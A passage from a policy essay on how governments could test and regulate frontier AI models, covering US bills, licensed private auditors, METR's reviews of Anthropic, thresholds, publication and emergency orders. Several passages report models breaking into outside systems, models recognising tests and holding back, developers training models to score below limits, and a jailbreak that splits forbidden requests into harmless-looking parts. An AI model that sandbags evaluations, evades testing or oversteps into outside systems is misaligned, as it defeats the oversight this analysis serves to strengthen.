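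Others think voluntary testing is enough. They can point to CAISI's agreements with five large developers and to the weaknesses Anthropic fixed after government tests. They can also argue that a statute could lock in methods that soon become outdated. The White House has long been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

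As in Britain, the record supports this argument much better for repairs to safeguards than for decisions to delay a release. The argument is also weak when a new developer declines to sign an agreement. Congress could keep cooperation voluntary for most work and require access only for models above a certain level of capability.

### After the midterms

Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers, and argues that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

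The CAISI bill is the most likely to pass. Its committee approved it unanimously, it costs little, and it places no requirements on developers. A new House majority could also change the rule that kept the funding at $20 million. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, but its limits on state law will be hard to pass. Many Democrats want to protect those laws, and Republicans are divided because some of their own states have passed AI rules, as Whittaker explains in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*. Mandatory evaluation before release is the least likely to pass. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*, written before the elections, also predicted that industry opposition and divisions among Democrats would weaken any law.

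Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs will have the subpoena power that Ro Khanna lacked when he wrote to Howard Lutnick in August. They could use it to demand the seven-page voluntary framework and CAISI's unpublished reports on American models. The administration might resist in court, but it could no longer just ignore the requests.

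## Private testers under public licence

Congress could let private organisations do much of the testing and have CAISI supervise them. The government would license the testers, set rules for their independence and methods, and receive their reports. Supporters call such a tester an independent verification organisation (IVO). *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a policy group that spent two years developing the model, says the harder question now is what verification should look like in practice. Much depends on who chooses the tester and who pays.

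### The Great American AI Act's licensed auditors

Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft from June, would make CAISI the licensing authority. The process would have six steps:

1. A would-be tester sends CAISI's director a plan explaining its methods and how it will keep them up to date. The director licenses it only if the plan is adequate and the tester is independent of the AI industry.
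2. Each developer of a frontier model with more than $500 million in revenue hires a licensed tester within a year of the law's enactment. Audits follow every six months.
3. The developer gives the tester unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. It can impose narrow limits to protect trade secrets, but the tester must report any that matter.
4. The tester reports to CAISI on whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety plan, whether that plan is good enough, and what needs fixing.
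5. Within 30 days the developer tells CAISI what it has done or intends to do, and attaches the tester's signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
6. If the developer's failure to comply poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the tester must refer the case to the attorney general within seven days.

The government could seek fines of up to $1 million a day from a developer that refused to hire a tester or withheld access. But as Transformer points out, the developer would not have to follow the tester's recommendations. If CAISI received a signed opinion that a developer's precautions were inadequate, it could order another audit or ask Congress to act, but it would have no power to stop the model.

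Under the draft, private firms would also decide whether precautions are acceptable by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests alone cannot settle that. A laboratory can estimate how often a model completes an attack, but it has no special expertise in how much medical progress would justify a given risk of mass deaths. Elected officials should decide that, or at least set a limit for the testers to apply.

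The audit rules would expire three years after enactment. Since developers would have up to a year to hire a tester, the system might produce only four or five rounds of reports. Few firms would build an expensive laboratory for such a short-lived market unless they expected Congress to renew the law.

The later FRONTIER Act keeps the licensed testers but changes several of the rules.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
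|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the tester | CAISI's director | Commerce's under secretary for AI security |
| Which developers need one | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the report | CAISI | The under secretary and the developer, at the same time |
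| What the public sees | CAISI's summaries of combined findings | A summary and a redacted copy of each report |
| What follows an imminent catastrophic risk | Referral to the attorney general within seven days, if the developer has broken the audit rules | Referral to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, for a possible emergency order |

Most of these changes are improvements. Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time gives the developer less chance to negotiate over the findings before officials see them. The 72-hour referral also gets the results of a private test to someone who can act on them. The higher revenue limit is harder to defend, because a smaller company can build a dangerous model too. The developer still chooses its own examiner under both measures.

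### A clearinghouse between the payer and the tester

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits but would not choose the auditor, so they could not hire a lenient firm or drop a strict one.

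The proposal compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies. Those companies still choose their own auditors, so the clearinghouse would go further by removing that choice.

Good experimental evidence for that step comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. For some factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with some of their measurements repeated as a check. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that auditors under the old system routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories then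 polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. An AI clearinghouse would also find it much harder to catch a careless auditor. An inspector can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon, but repeating a test of a frontier model takes skilled people and the developer's cooperation.

The clearinghouse's biggest weakness is that developers could decline to join. A company that expected a bad report would have the most reason to stay out, and one that disliked its auditor could stop paying. If only a few developers joined, the clearinghouse would also depend heavily on each one's fees. Congress could fix this by legally requiring developers to undergo audits, as in the Great American AI Act, and having a clearinghouse assign the auditors.

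### What METR could do at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has no government licence and works by agreement with developers. Its reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what a private tester can do inside a frontier company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims that people did not intend. Its arguments concern both what the models can do and how Anthropic trains and monitors them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this case for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers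 made small changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

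A pass or fail result would have hidden most of this. Anthropic would have passed, though the reason for passing weakens as models become more capable. The public also learned something about the withheld examples without seeing them, which is one of the most useful things an outside reviewer can provide.

METR had much deeper access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

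The public could check less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A licensed tester would face the same conflict between access and publication, but both congressional designs would let officials see the full report and check its reasoning.

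Preparing records for an outside reviewer can also reveal problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. While collecting records to share with METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

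None of this gave METR any control over the company. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. No law required Anthropic to answer that criticism or hold back a model because of it.

### Speed, pay and growth

The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argues that private testers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technologies as the developers. They can hire people and buy equipment without waiting for government procedures. But METR's October review appeared more than three months after the date of the models it covered, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. Their task was narrower, since they measured one kind of ability while METR judged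 a company's whole argument. Still, the comparison suggests that the type of test and the timing of access matter more than whether the tester is public or private.

Pay is a better argument for private testers. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay its experts up to the vice president's salary, which is well below what leading AI researchers can earn at a developer. Private testers would have no such limit. But they would recruit from the same small group of specialists as CAISI, so they would probably hire some of their staff from the government office meant to supervise them.

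The strongest argument for licensing private testers is that their capacity can grow with the industry. If three more companies start building frontier models, testers can collect three more audit fees. A public agency has to wait for an appropriation, and a House rule kept Congress from authorising more than $20 million for CAISI even though members of both parties wanted to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that one private organisation can examine several companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's one-month pilot.

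The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, including *Slaughter*, will erode neutral technical oversight by government. The White House's removal of Collin Burns from CAISI after four days illustrates the danger. Private testers would be harder to dismiss, but they would need a licence from officials who answer to the president. Congress would therefore have to limit the grounds for revoking a licence and let testers challenge a revocation in court.

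### Testers who depend on the companies they test

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The FAA had a related problem at Boeing, where the company's own employees certified much of the 737 MAX. Independent firms would be in a better position because an AI developer could not dismiss or demote their staff, though the developer could still hire a different firm next time.

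The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this. It separately requires annual audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. For these audits, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. These rules prohibit open bribes, but an auditor can still expect more work if it is lenient with the client. Longer appointments that only the government could end would help, as would the clearinghouse's system of assigning auditors.

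Money is only one source of bias. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) criticised a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

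Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot send its supervisors away. The point about social ties is a weaker argument for public testers, because AISI and CAISI have also recruited from the frontier companies. METR's criticisms of Anthropic in May and October also suggest that it was willing to disappoint the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have been harsher, so a licensing law should require testers to disclose such ties and keep the most closely connected staff off an audit.

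The shortage of qualified firms may be harder to fix. If only three testers were licensed, officials might tolerate poor work rather than revoke a licence and lose a third of the market. The Great American AI Act draft could make the shortage worse, because it would require CAISI to revoke a tester's licence if a model the tester had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for a tester that had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair. It also delays the developers' duty until a year after the first capable firm gets a licence, and calls for annual reports from Congress's auditors on the market and the testers' independence.

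Both measures would protect licensed testers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, the risk of an enormous claim might keep firms out of the market. But fear of being sued is one of the main things keeping other auditors careful, and if Congress removes it, officials will have to do more to keep testers careful themselves.

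Developers will also try to influence the rules. Anthropic has drafted its own bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Congress should listen to companies because they know a great deal about how audits would work, but it also needs its own advisers who can tell which changes would weaken the tests.

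### How much public capacity supervision would need

A government that cannot test models itself cannot tell whether a licensed tester has done the job well. Officials who only read the reports might notice a missing section or an obvious contradiction, but they would probably miss weak prompts or too little computing power, either of which can make a dangerous model look harmless.

To estimate roughly how many staff are required, suppose there are eight developers and five licensed testers, each developer is audited twice a year, and an employee works 45 weeks a year.

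| Task | Assumed work | Full-time technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Examine 16 audit reports | Four people for six weeks per report | 8.5 |
| Repeat the main tests on one model from each developer | Six people for eight weeks per model | 8.5 |
| Inspect the five testers | Four people for ten weeks per tester | 4.5 |
| Respond to incidents and run classified tests | A permanent team | 8 |
| Total | | About 30 |

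The Federation of American Scientists' earlier plan for a larger CAISI implies a yearly cost of roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, including computing and other expenses. Thirty people would cost about $25 million to $30 million a year, not counting construction of a secure facility. The assumptions could easily be wrong by half in either direction, but even half of the lower figure would take most of the roughly $15 million CAISI had in 2026, leaving little for its other work. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act would be enough. The FRONTIER Act would create the same kind of supervisory work without authorising money for it.

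Some testing has to stay with the government, including tests that rely on secret data. The government also needs a team that can examine a model within days of an incident, because the developer's usual tester may have missed the problem and has its own reputation to protect.

Supervisors also need permission to use what they learn. The Great American AI Act directs CAISI to refer audit findings for enforcement but, like the AI Security and Innovation Act, limits how governments can use what companies give CAISI. A developer could argue that this limit covers the audit reports. Unless Congress exempts them, CAISI could pay for thirty experts and then lose in court when it tries to act on their work.

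## Design choices that connect test results to decisions

Outside tests of frontier models have become common, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on how testers should disclose the results or how anyone should act on them. A legislature that wants tests to affect decisions needs to set rules for both in advance, because agreement will be harder to reach once a particular company's model is at stake.

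### One body or two

AISI tests models for Britain, but no British regulator is responsible for acting on its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, wants to close this gap with a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

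A regulator could do its own testing. The people who run a test know its weak points, such as whether a model failed because the task was too hard or the prompt was poor. Much of this knowledge is lost in a written report, so an official in another agency may treat a rough estimate as a firm one. The Tony Blair Institute made a similar case for a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would be the "brain" of a British and later an international regulator. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* argues that controlling AI will probably remain a research problem, so research and regulation need to be unusually close.

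The main argument for separating testing from regulation is that developers speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the FAA, and the FAA may not use the reports against them unless they concern an accident or a crime. Germany hopes for similar openness with its new institute, whose mandate LawAI describes as purely non-regulatory. But the institute's first staff come from two regulators, including the Bundesnetzagentur, and developers may reasonably wonder how well that agency's employees can keep information from it.

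Separating testing from regulation also helps keep the science impartial. An agency that has restricted a model has a reason to defend the test behind its decision, and if its scientists later find that the test exaggerated the danger, publishing the correction will help the company's lawyers. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974, partly because accident investigators sometimes have to criticise the regulator.

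According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessment and that the agencies keep the final decision. These centres would be more independent of industry than of government, because they take no money from the developers they would assess but already work for the agencies that would make the decision.

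Even a tester with no legal power can have a conflict of interest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. AISI's best-documented successes came from helping developers repair their safeguards. If Parliament asked it to judge those safeguards, it would be assessing some of its own work. One team should therefore advise on repairs and another should test them.

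In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). That organisation is private and is funded by fees from brokers. It writes rules for them, inspects them and fines them, under the supervision of a government commission. An AI version could pay well and act quickly, but it would have far fewer members, and two or three of them could dominate it.

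For frontier models, two legally linked public bodies, one to test and one to regulate, seem better than a single agency. The tester would have its own director and budget and the right to publish its findings, and the regulator would have to respond to them. The regulator would still need some specialists of its own to question the tester's reports. A country with too few experts for two bodies could put both jobs in one agency and give the chief tester the same protections.

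### Compelled or voluntary access

Two senior British officials publicly disagreed about compulsory testing on the first weekend of December 2026. On Saturday, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models before commercial release, and wanted this to be an established requirement, as in aviation and medicine. The next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that the leading developers are American and Chinese, and that a British law could leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself.

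Reynolds's worry is realistic, but Britain can also lose access without passing a law. This happened in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Researchers told MPs in July that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The risk also depends on what a law requires. Reynolds spoke of legislation to restrict the pace of development, but a duty to lend testers a copy of a finished model would burden a company far less than a power to delay its launch.

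His own government has already sought something like that duty. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The two positions are compatible, because ministers can want the power to test a model without wanting to test every model before release.

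Defenders of voluntary access can cite its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Mythos in April. A company can obey a legal order by handing over a model and documents, but it is much harder to order its engineers to explain which safeguard worries them most.

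A voluntary testing system is weak because developers can refuse to take part. In 2024 a Commons committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and the committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Rost notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public about a refusal. A voluntary system therefore burdens only the companies that cooperate, and the others can refuse without public embarrassment.

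A regulator that used its power to order access only when negotiation failed would keep most of the benefits of cooperation. The developer and the tester would first try to agree on terms. If they had not agreed within, say, a week, the regulator could order a minimum level of access and publicly report that it had to. Companies that offered more than the minimum could get a faster review.

Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could also let a developer accumulate large numbers of them only if it accepts oversight, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests. This would give the United States a powerful incentive to offer developers, but Britain would have to rely mainly on controlling access to its customers.

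### What should trigger action

Suppose a law bars a model from general sale if it completes a simulated network attack in at least three of ten attempts with its safeguards off. One model succeeds four times, but its safeguards have withstood weeks of expert attack. Another succeeds twice, but the testers suspect that it recognised the test and held back. This fixed threshold would bar the first model and allow the second, although the second may well be more dangerous.

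Fixed thresholds have advantages. Developers can plan for them, officials can apply them quickly, and a minister who wants to favour one company has to change the rule for every company. Legislatures can also debate them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified, and said that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

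Choosing what to measure is difficult. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose AI has no settled standard of correctness for most of what people ask it to do. They cite a study in which computer programs that passed automated tests were often still unfit for use, even though success in coding should be easy to check. Their subject is policing, and a break-in to a computer network is easier to score than a police report. But a benchmark for cyberattacks can also miss what matters, and a developer that knows the benchmark can train its model to score below the limit. Rost cites research in which models detected with up to 80 percent accuracy that they were being tested.

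Expert judgement handles such cases better because experts can weigh a suspicious score together with the strength of the safeguards and the model's likely users. They can also respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the law passed. However, a developer cannot predict what a panel will decide, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the panel followed the evidence or gave in to pressure.

A duty to explain leaves the decision with an official but makes the testers harder to ignore. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the US transportation secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. Congress and the courts can then examine the reply. An official determined not to act can still send a vague reply, however, and 90 days is much too long for a frontier model. International nuclear inspections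 show what can happen without a firm deadline. Rost points out that the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency formally found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations.

These methods work best together. Crossing the threshold would automatically trigger a short hold on the release, which an official could lift only by publishing reasons. Scoring below the threshold would not clear a model automatically, because a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. The testers could still recommend a hold, and the official would have to explain why if they rejected that advice.

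The process behind the threshold also needs to be fair. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop where some participants wanted developers to first estimate how a model could cause harm, and outside evaluators to then challenge or extend that estimate with their own information. This makes good use of what developers know, as long as the evaluators have enough time and access to disagree.

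### What to publish

Publishing a full account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. Publishing the questions can also ruin a test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. AISI keeps some details of its methods confidential to keep developers from gaming its tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

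Secrecy also makes testing mistakes harder to catch. Someone who sees only a final score cannot tell whether the testers wrote weak prompts, stopped too early or counted a run in which the model cheated. An agency's own staff may miss such mistakes for years if they all learned the same methods. Publication also matters to other governments, which, as CEPA observes, don't want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments.

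A public summary can give the scores, the margin of error, the computing budget and the testers' conclusion without publishing any working attacks. But the agency chooses what to emphasise. The law could reduce this problem by listing what every summary must contain, including a description of anything the agency withheld and who decided to withhold it. The list should also cover refusals of access.

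Delaying publication works for information that is dangerous only temporarily. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details, and testers could do the same when they find a way around a model's safeguards. Delay does little to reduce the risk from advice about pathogens, because that advice stays just as dangerous over time.

When test evidence is classified, a government can give outside scientists clearance to read all of it. These reviewers would publish an opinion on whether the evidence supports the testers' conclusion, without releasing the evidence itself. Clearances can take many months, so the government would have to recruit reviewers well before it needed them. Reviewers who can lose their clearances may also hesitate to embarrass the officials who grant them. Fixed terms would help, as would letting a court or a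 legislative committee choose some of the reviewers.

The government can publish its rules for choosing who gets early access to a model without revealing dangerous details. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. A hospital could then check whether it qualifies, even if the government kept the partners' names secret.

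### Limits on emergency orders

Sometimes officials have to act before a proper test is possible. If a company reports on a Friday evening that criminals can use a new model to break into banks, nobody should have to wait for a hearing on Monday. This urgency is a good reason to let a regulator issue the first order alone, but not to let the order continue for months on the same terms, because every check described here can take place after the model is offline.

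An expiry date is the simplest check, and its value depends on the rules for renewal. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. American presidents can renew a national emergency every year with a notice, and the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than four decades. An order against an AI model could expire after 30 days. The regulator could renew it once, on new evidence, and any further renewal would need a court's consent.

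The regulator should also have to give written reasons within a day or two. These reasons should describe the danger and the evidence, explain why a narrower step would not be enough, and state what the developer has to do to end the restriction. That last requirement would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because one reported condition for ending its suspension was outside its control.

Court review is harder to arrange when the evidence is secret. British courts can hold closed hearings in which a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party. The advocate normally cannot discuss the material with that party after seeing it. This is a serious handicap in a technical case, because a developer's engineers might see at once that a supposed attack does not work. The judge should therefore have an independent technical adviser,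 and the regulator should have to give the developer at least enough detail to reproduce the fault.

Telling the legislature takes little effort and can be done within three days. Senior members of the main opposition party should receive the same papers and have the right to question the officials, because telling only the government's supporters would achieve little.

An order to stop selling a model should stay in force until the court rules, and the court should have to rule quickly. Officials may otherwise object that a company will use these procedures to keep a dangerous model on sale. An innocent company could still lose two weeks of sales. That loss is substantial but limited, and it gives the company a strong reason to cooperate with a fast independent test.

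### Money and staff that grow with the work

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends a permanent agency with adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. The amount of funding the agency needs will change from year to year. The number of models may rise, and each may take longer to test, because testers need longer and harder tasks to find the limits of a more capable system.

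A rough calculation of staffing and cost could rest on the following assumptions. A full test takes 60 weeks of staff time, reviewing an update takes three weeks, and an employee works 45 weeks a year. Another 20 people handle incidents, research and management. Each technical employee costs about $900,000 a year, including computing and overheads, in line with the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a larger CAISI. UK AISI's figure is similar, at £66 million a year for more than 100 technical staff.

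| | This year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 12 | 24 |
| Staff time for each full test | 60 weeks | 90 weeks |
| Updates | 30 | 60 |
| Staff for tests and updates | 18 | 52 |
| Total staff | 38 | 72 |
| Annual cost | $34 million | $65 million |

If the number of models doubles and each takes 50% more work to test, an agency needs almost three times as many testing staff. If its budget stayed at $34 million, it could fully test only seven of the 24 new models. It would probably run shorter tests and still report that it had tested every model, without disclosing the shortfall.

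A levy on developers' revenue, at a rate the legislature sets, could fund government testing. A fee for each model would be worse, since a company could avoid it by calling a new model an update. According to Business Quarter, Metreweli contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. A levy of 0.01 percent on that spending would raise £200 million. No single government could tax all of it, but even a much smaller base would support a serious laboratory.

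A levy creates a risk of capture if companies can bargain over the rate, as American drug makers do over the FDA's fees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. The tax authority could collect the levy, and a formula could set the tester's budget from the number of models and the hours each test took. Auditors would need to check those hours, because the formula would reward the tester for working slowly.

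A government cannot build a team of fifty specialists in two years with money alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends expanding their capacity as the scope of their work grows and involving several organisations where one lacks the skills. A government could keep a list of cleared laboratories and pay them to help when several developers release models in the same month.

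Agreeing on changes in advance could reduce work. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA lets a company submit a plan of future changes. The company can then make the agreed changes without a new authorisation, but needs one for anything outside the plan. Rost calls this the standout innovation of the system. A similar plan for a frontier model might allow faster answers and new languages, but not new tools or further training on computer security. Developers would have to report every change, and testers would check a random sample.

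### One model from notice to appeal

Heron is an imaginary frontier model whose developer wants to release it to the public 45 days after notifying the government. The country has a testing institute and a separate regulator. The law sets a threshold of three successes in ten attempts at a simulated network attack, with the model's safeguards off.

| Day | Step | Responsible body | Where delay or capture could enter |
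|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice, with a risk assessment and the company's own test results | Developer | The company calls a new model an update |
| 5 | Access to versions with and without safeguards | Developer | It supplies a limited version; the regulator can order full access from day 7 |
| 5–12 | Automated tests | Institute | Other models are waiting for the same computers |
| 12–26 | Expert attacks and the network test | Institute | A tester hopes to work for the developer |
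| 26 | Heron passes the threshold and a hold begins | Institute | Managers press the testers to discount some runs |
| 26–31 | Check of the draft report for factual errors | Developer | The company lobbies to soften the conclusions |
| 33 | Recommendation to the regulator and the developer at the same time | Institute | Testers who have worked closely with the company give it the benefit of the doubt |
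| 38 | Decision with written reasons | Regulator | A minister intervenes, or the regulator misses the deadline |
| 40 | Public summary | Regulator and institute | Officials remove embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones |
| 41–52 | Appeal | Tribunal | Either side asks for more time |
| 50–57 | Test of the repaired safeguards | A second team at the institute | The team doesn't want to contradict colleagues who advised on the repair |
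| 60 | Public release | Regulator lifts the hold | The regulator adds new conditions |

Heron completes the attack in six of its ten attempts. The testers also get past its filters by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. They recommend letting vetted organisations use the model from the planned date and delaying the public release until the developer has repaired the filters. The regulator agrees, and will lift the hold once the known method has stopped working and a week of fresh attacks has revealed no other reliable one. It also requires the developer to keep a record of every customer's conversations for a year.

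The developer appeals to a tribunal with a judge and two technical members. It argues that the simulated network had no defenders, so the score exaggerates the danger. The tribunal rejects this, because the threshold in the law refers to that test and the company had known about it for months. But it strikes out the rule on conversations, because the regulator never explained in its reasons how a year of records would stop an attack. The repaired filters pass a week later, and the public gets Heron 15 days late.

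The rules should say what happens if the regulator misses its deadline on day 38. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model through when the office is overworked, as the FDA might have done with thalidomide, while automatic refusal could let officials block a company without ever giving a reason. A better rule would allow one ten-day extension, with a published explanation, and then let the tribunal decide.

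Capture is probably most likely when the developer checks the draft report. The check is needed because testers make mistakes, but it also gives the company several private days with the people writing the conclusions. The developer should make all its comments in writing, and the regulator should receive them with the final report. When AISI was new, a British parliamentary report urged better protection against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Groupthink is the harder problem, since honest testers and engineers with the same training can easily agree on a wrong answer. It would help if a laboratory in another country occasionally repeated the tests.

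Suppose that on day 75 a cloud company that hosts Heron reports a new way past the filters. The regulator restricts Heron to vetted customers that evening. By day 78, the regulator has sent its reasons to the developer and the legislature, and the institute has tried to reproduce the attack. If the institute can't reproduce it, the regulator must lift the order or explain what other evidence it has. If the institute can, the tribunal hears the developer by day 85, and the order expires on day 105 unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

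The procedure would change if the developer planned to publish Heron's weights. Anyone could then remove the filters, so repairing them would not justify lifting the hold, and the regulator would have to base its decision mainly on the six successes in ten. It could ask for further training to weaken the dangerous ability, which is one of the remedies that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes. The institute would then have to check that a user could not easily restore that ability. The tribunal would also have to rule before publication, because an emergency order on day 75 could not recall published copies.
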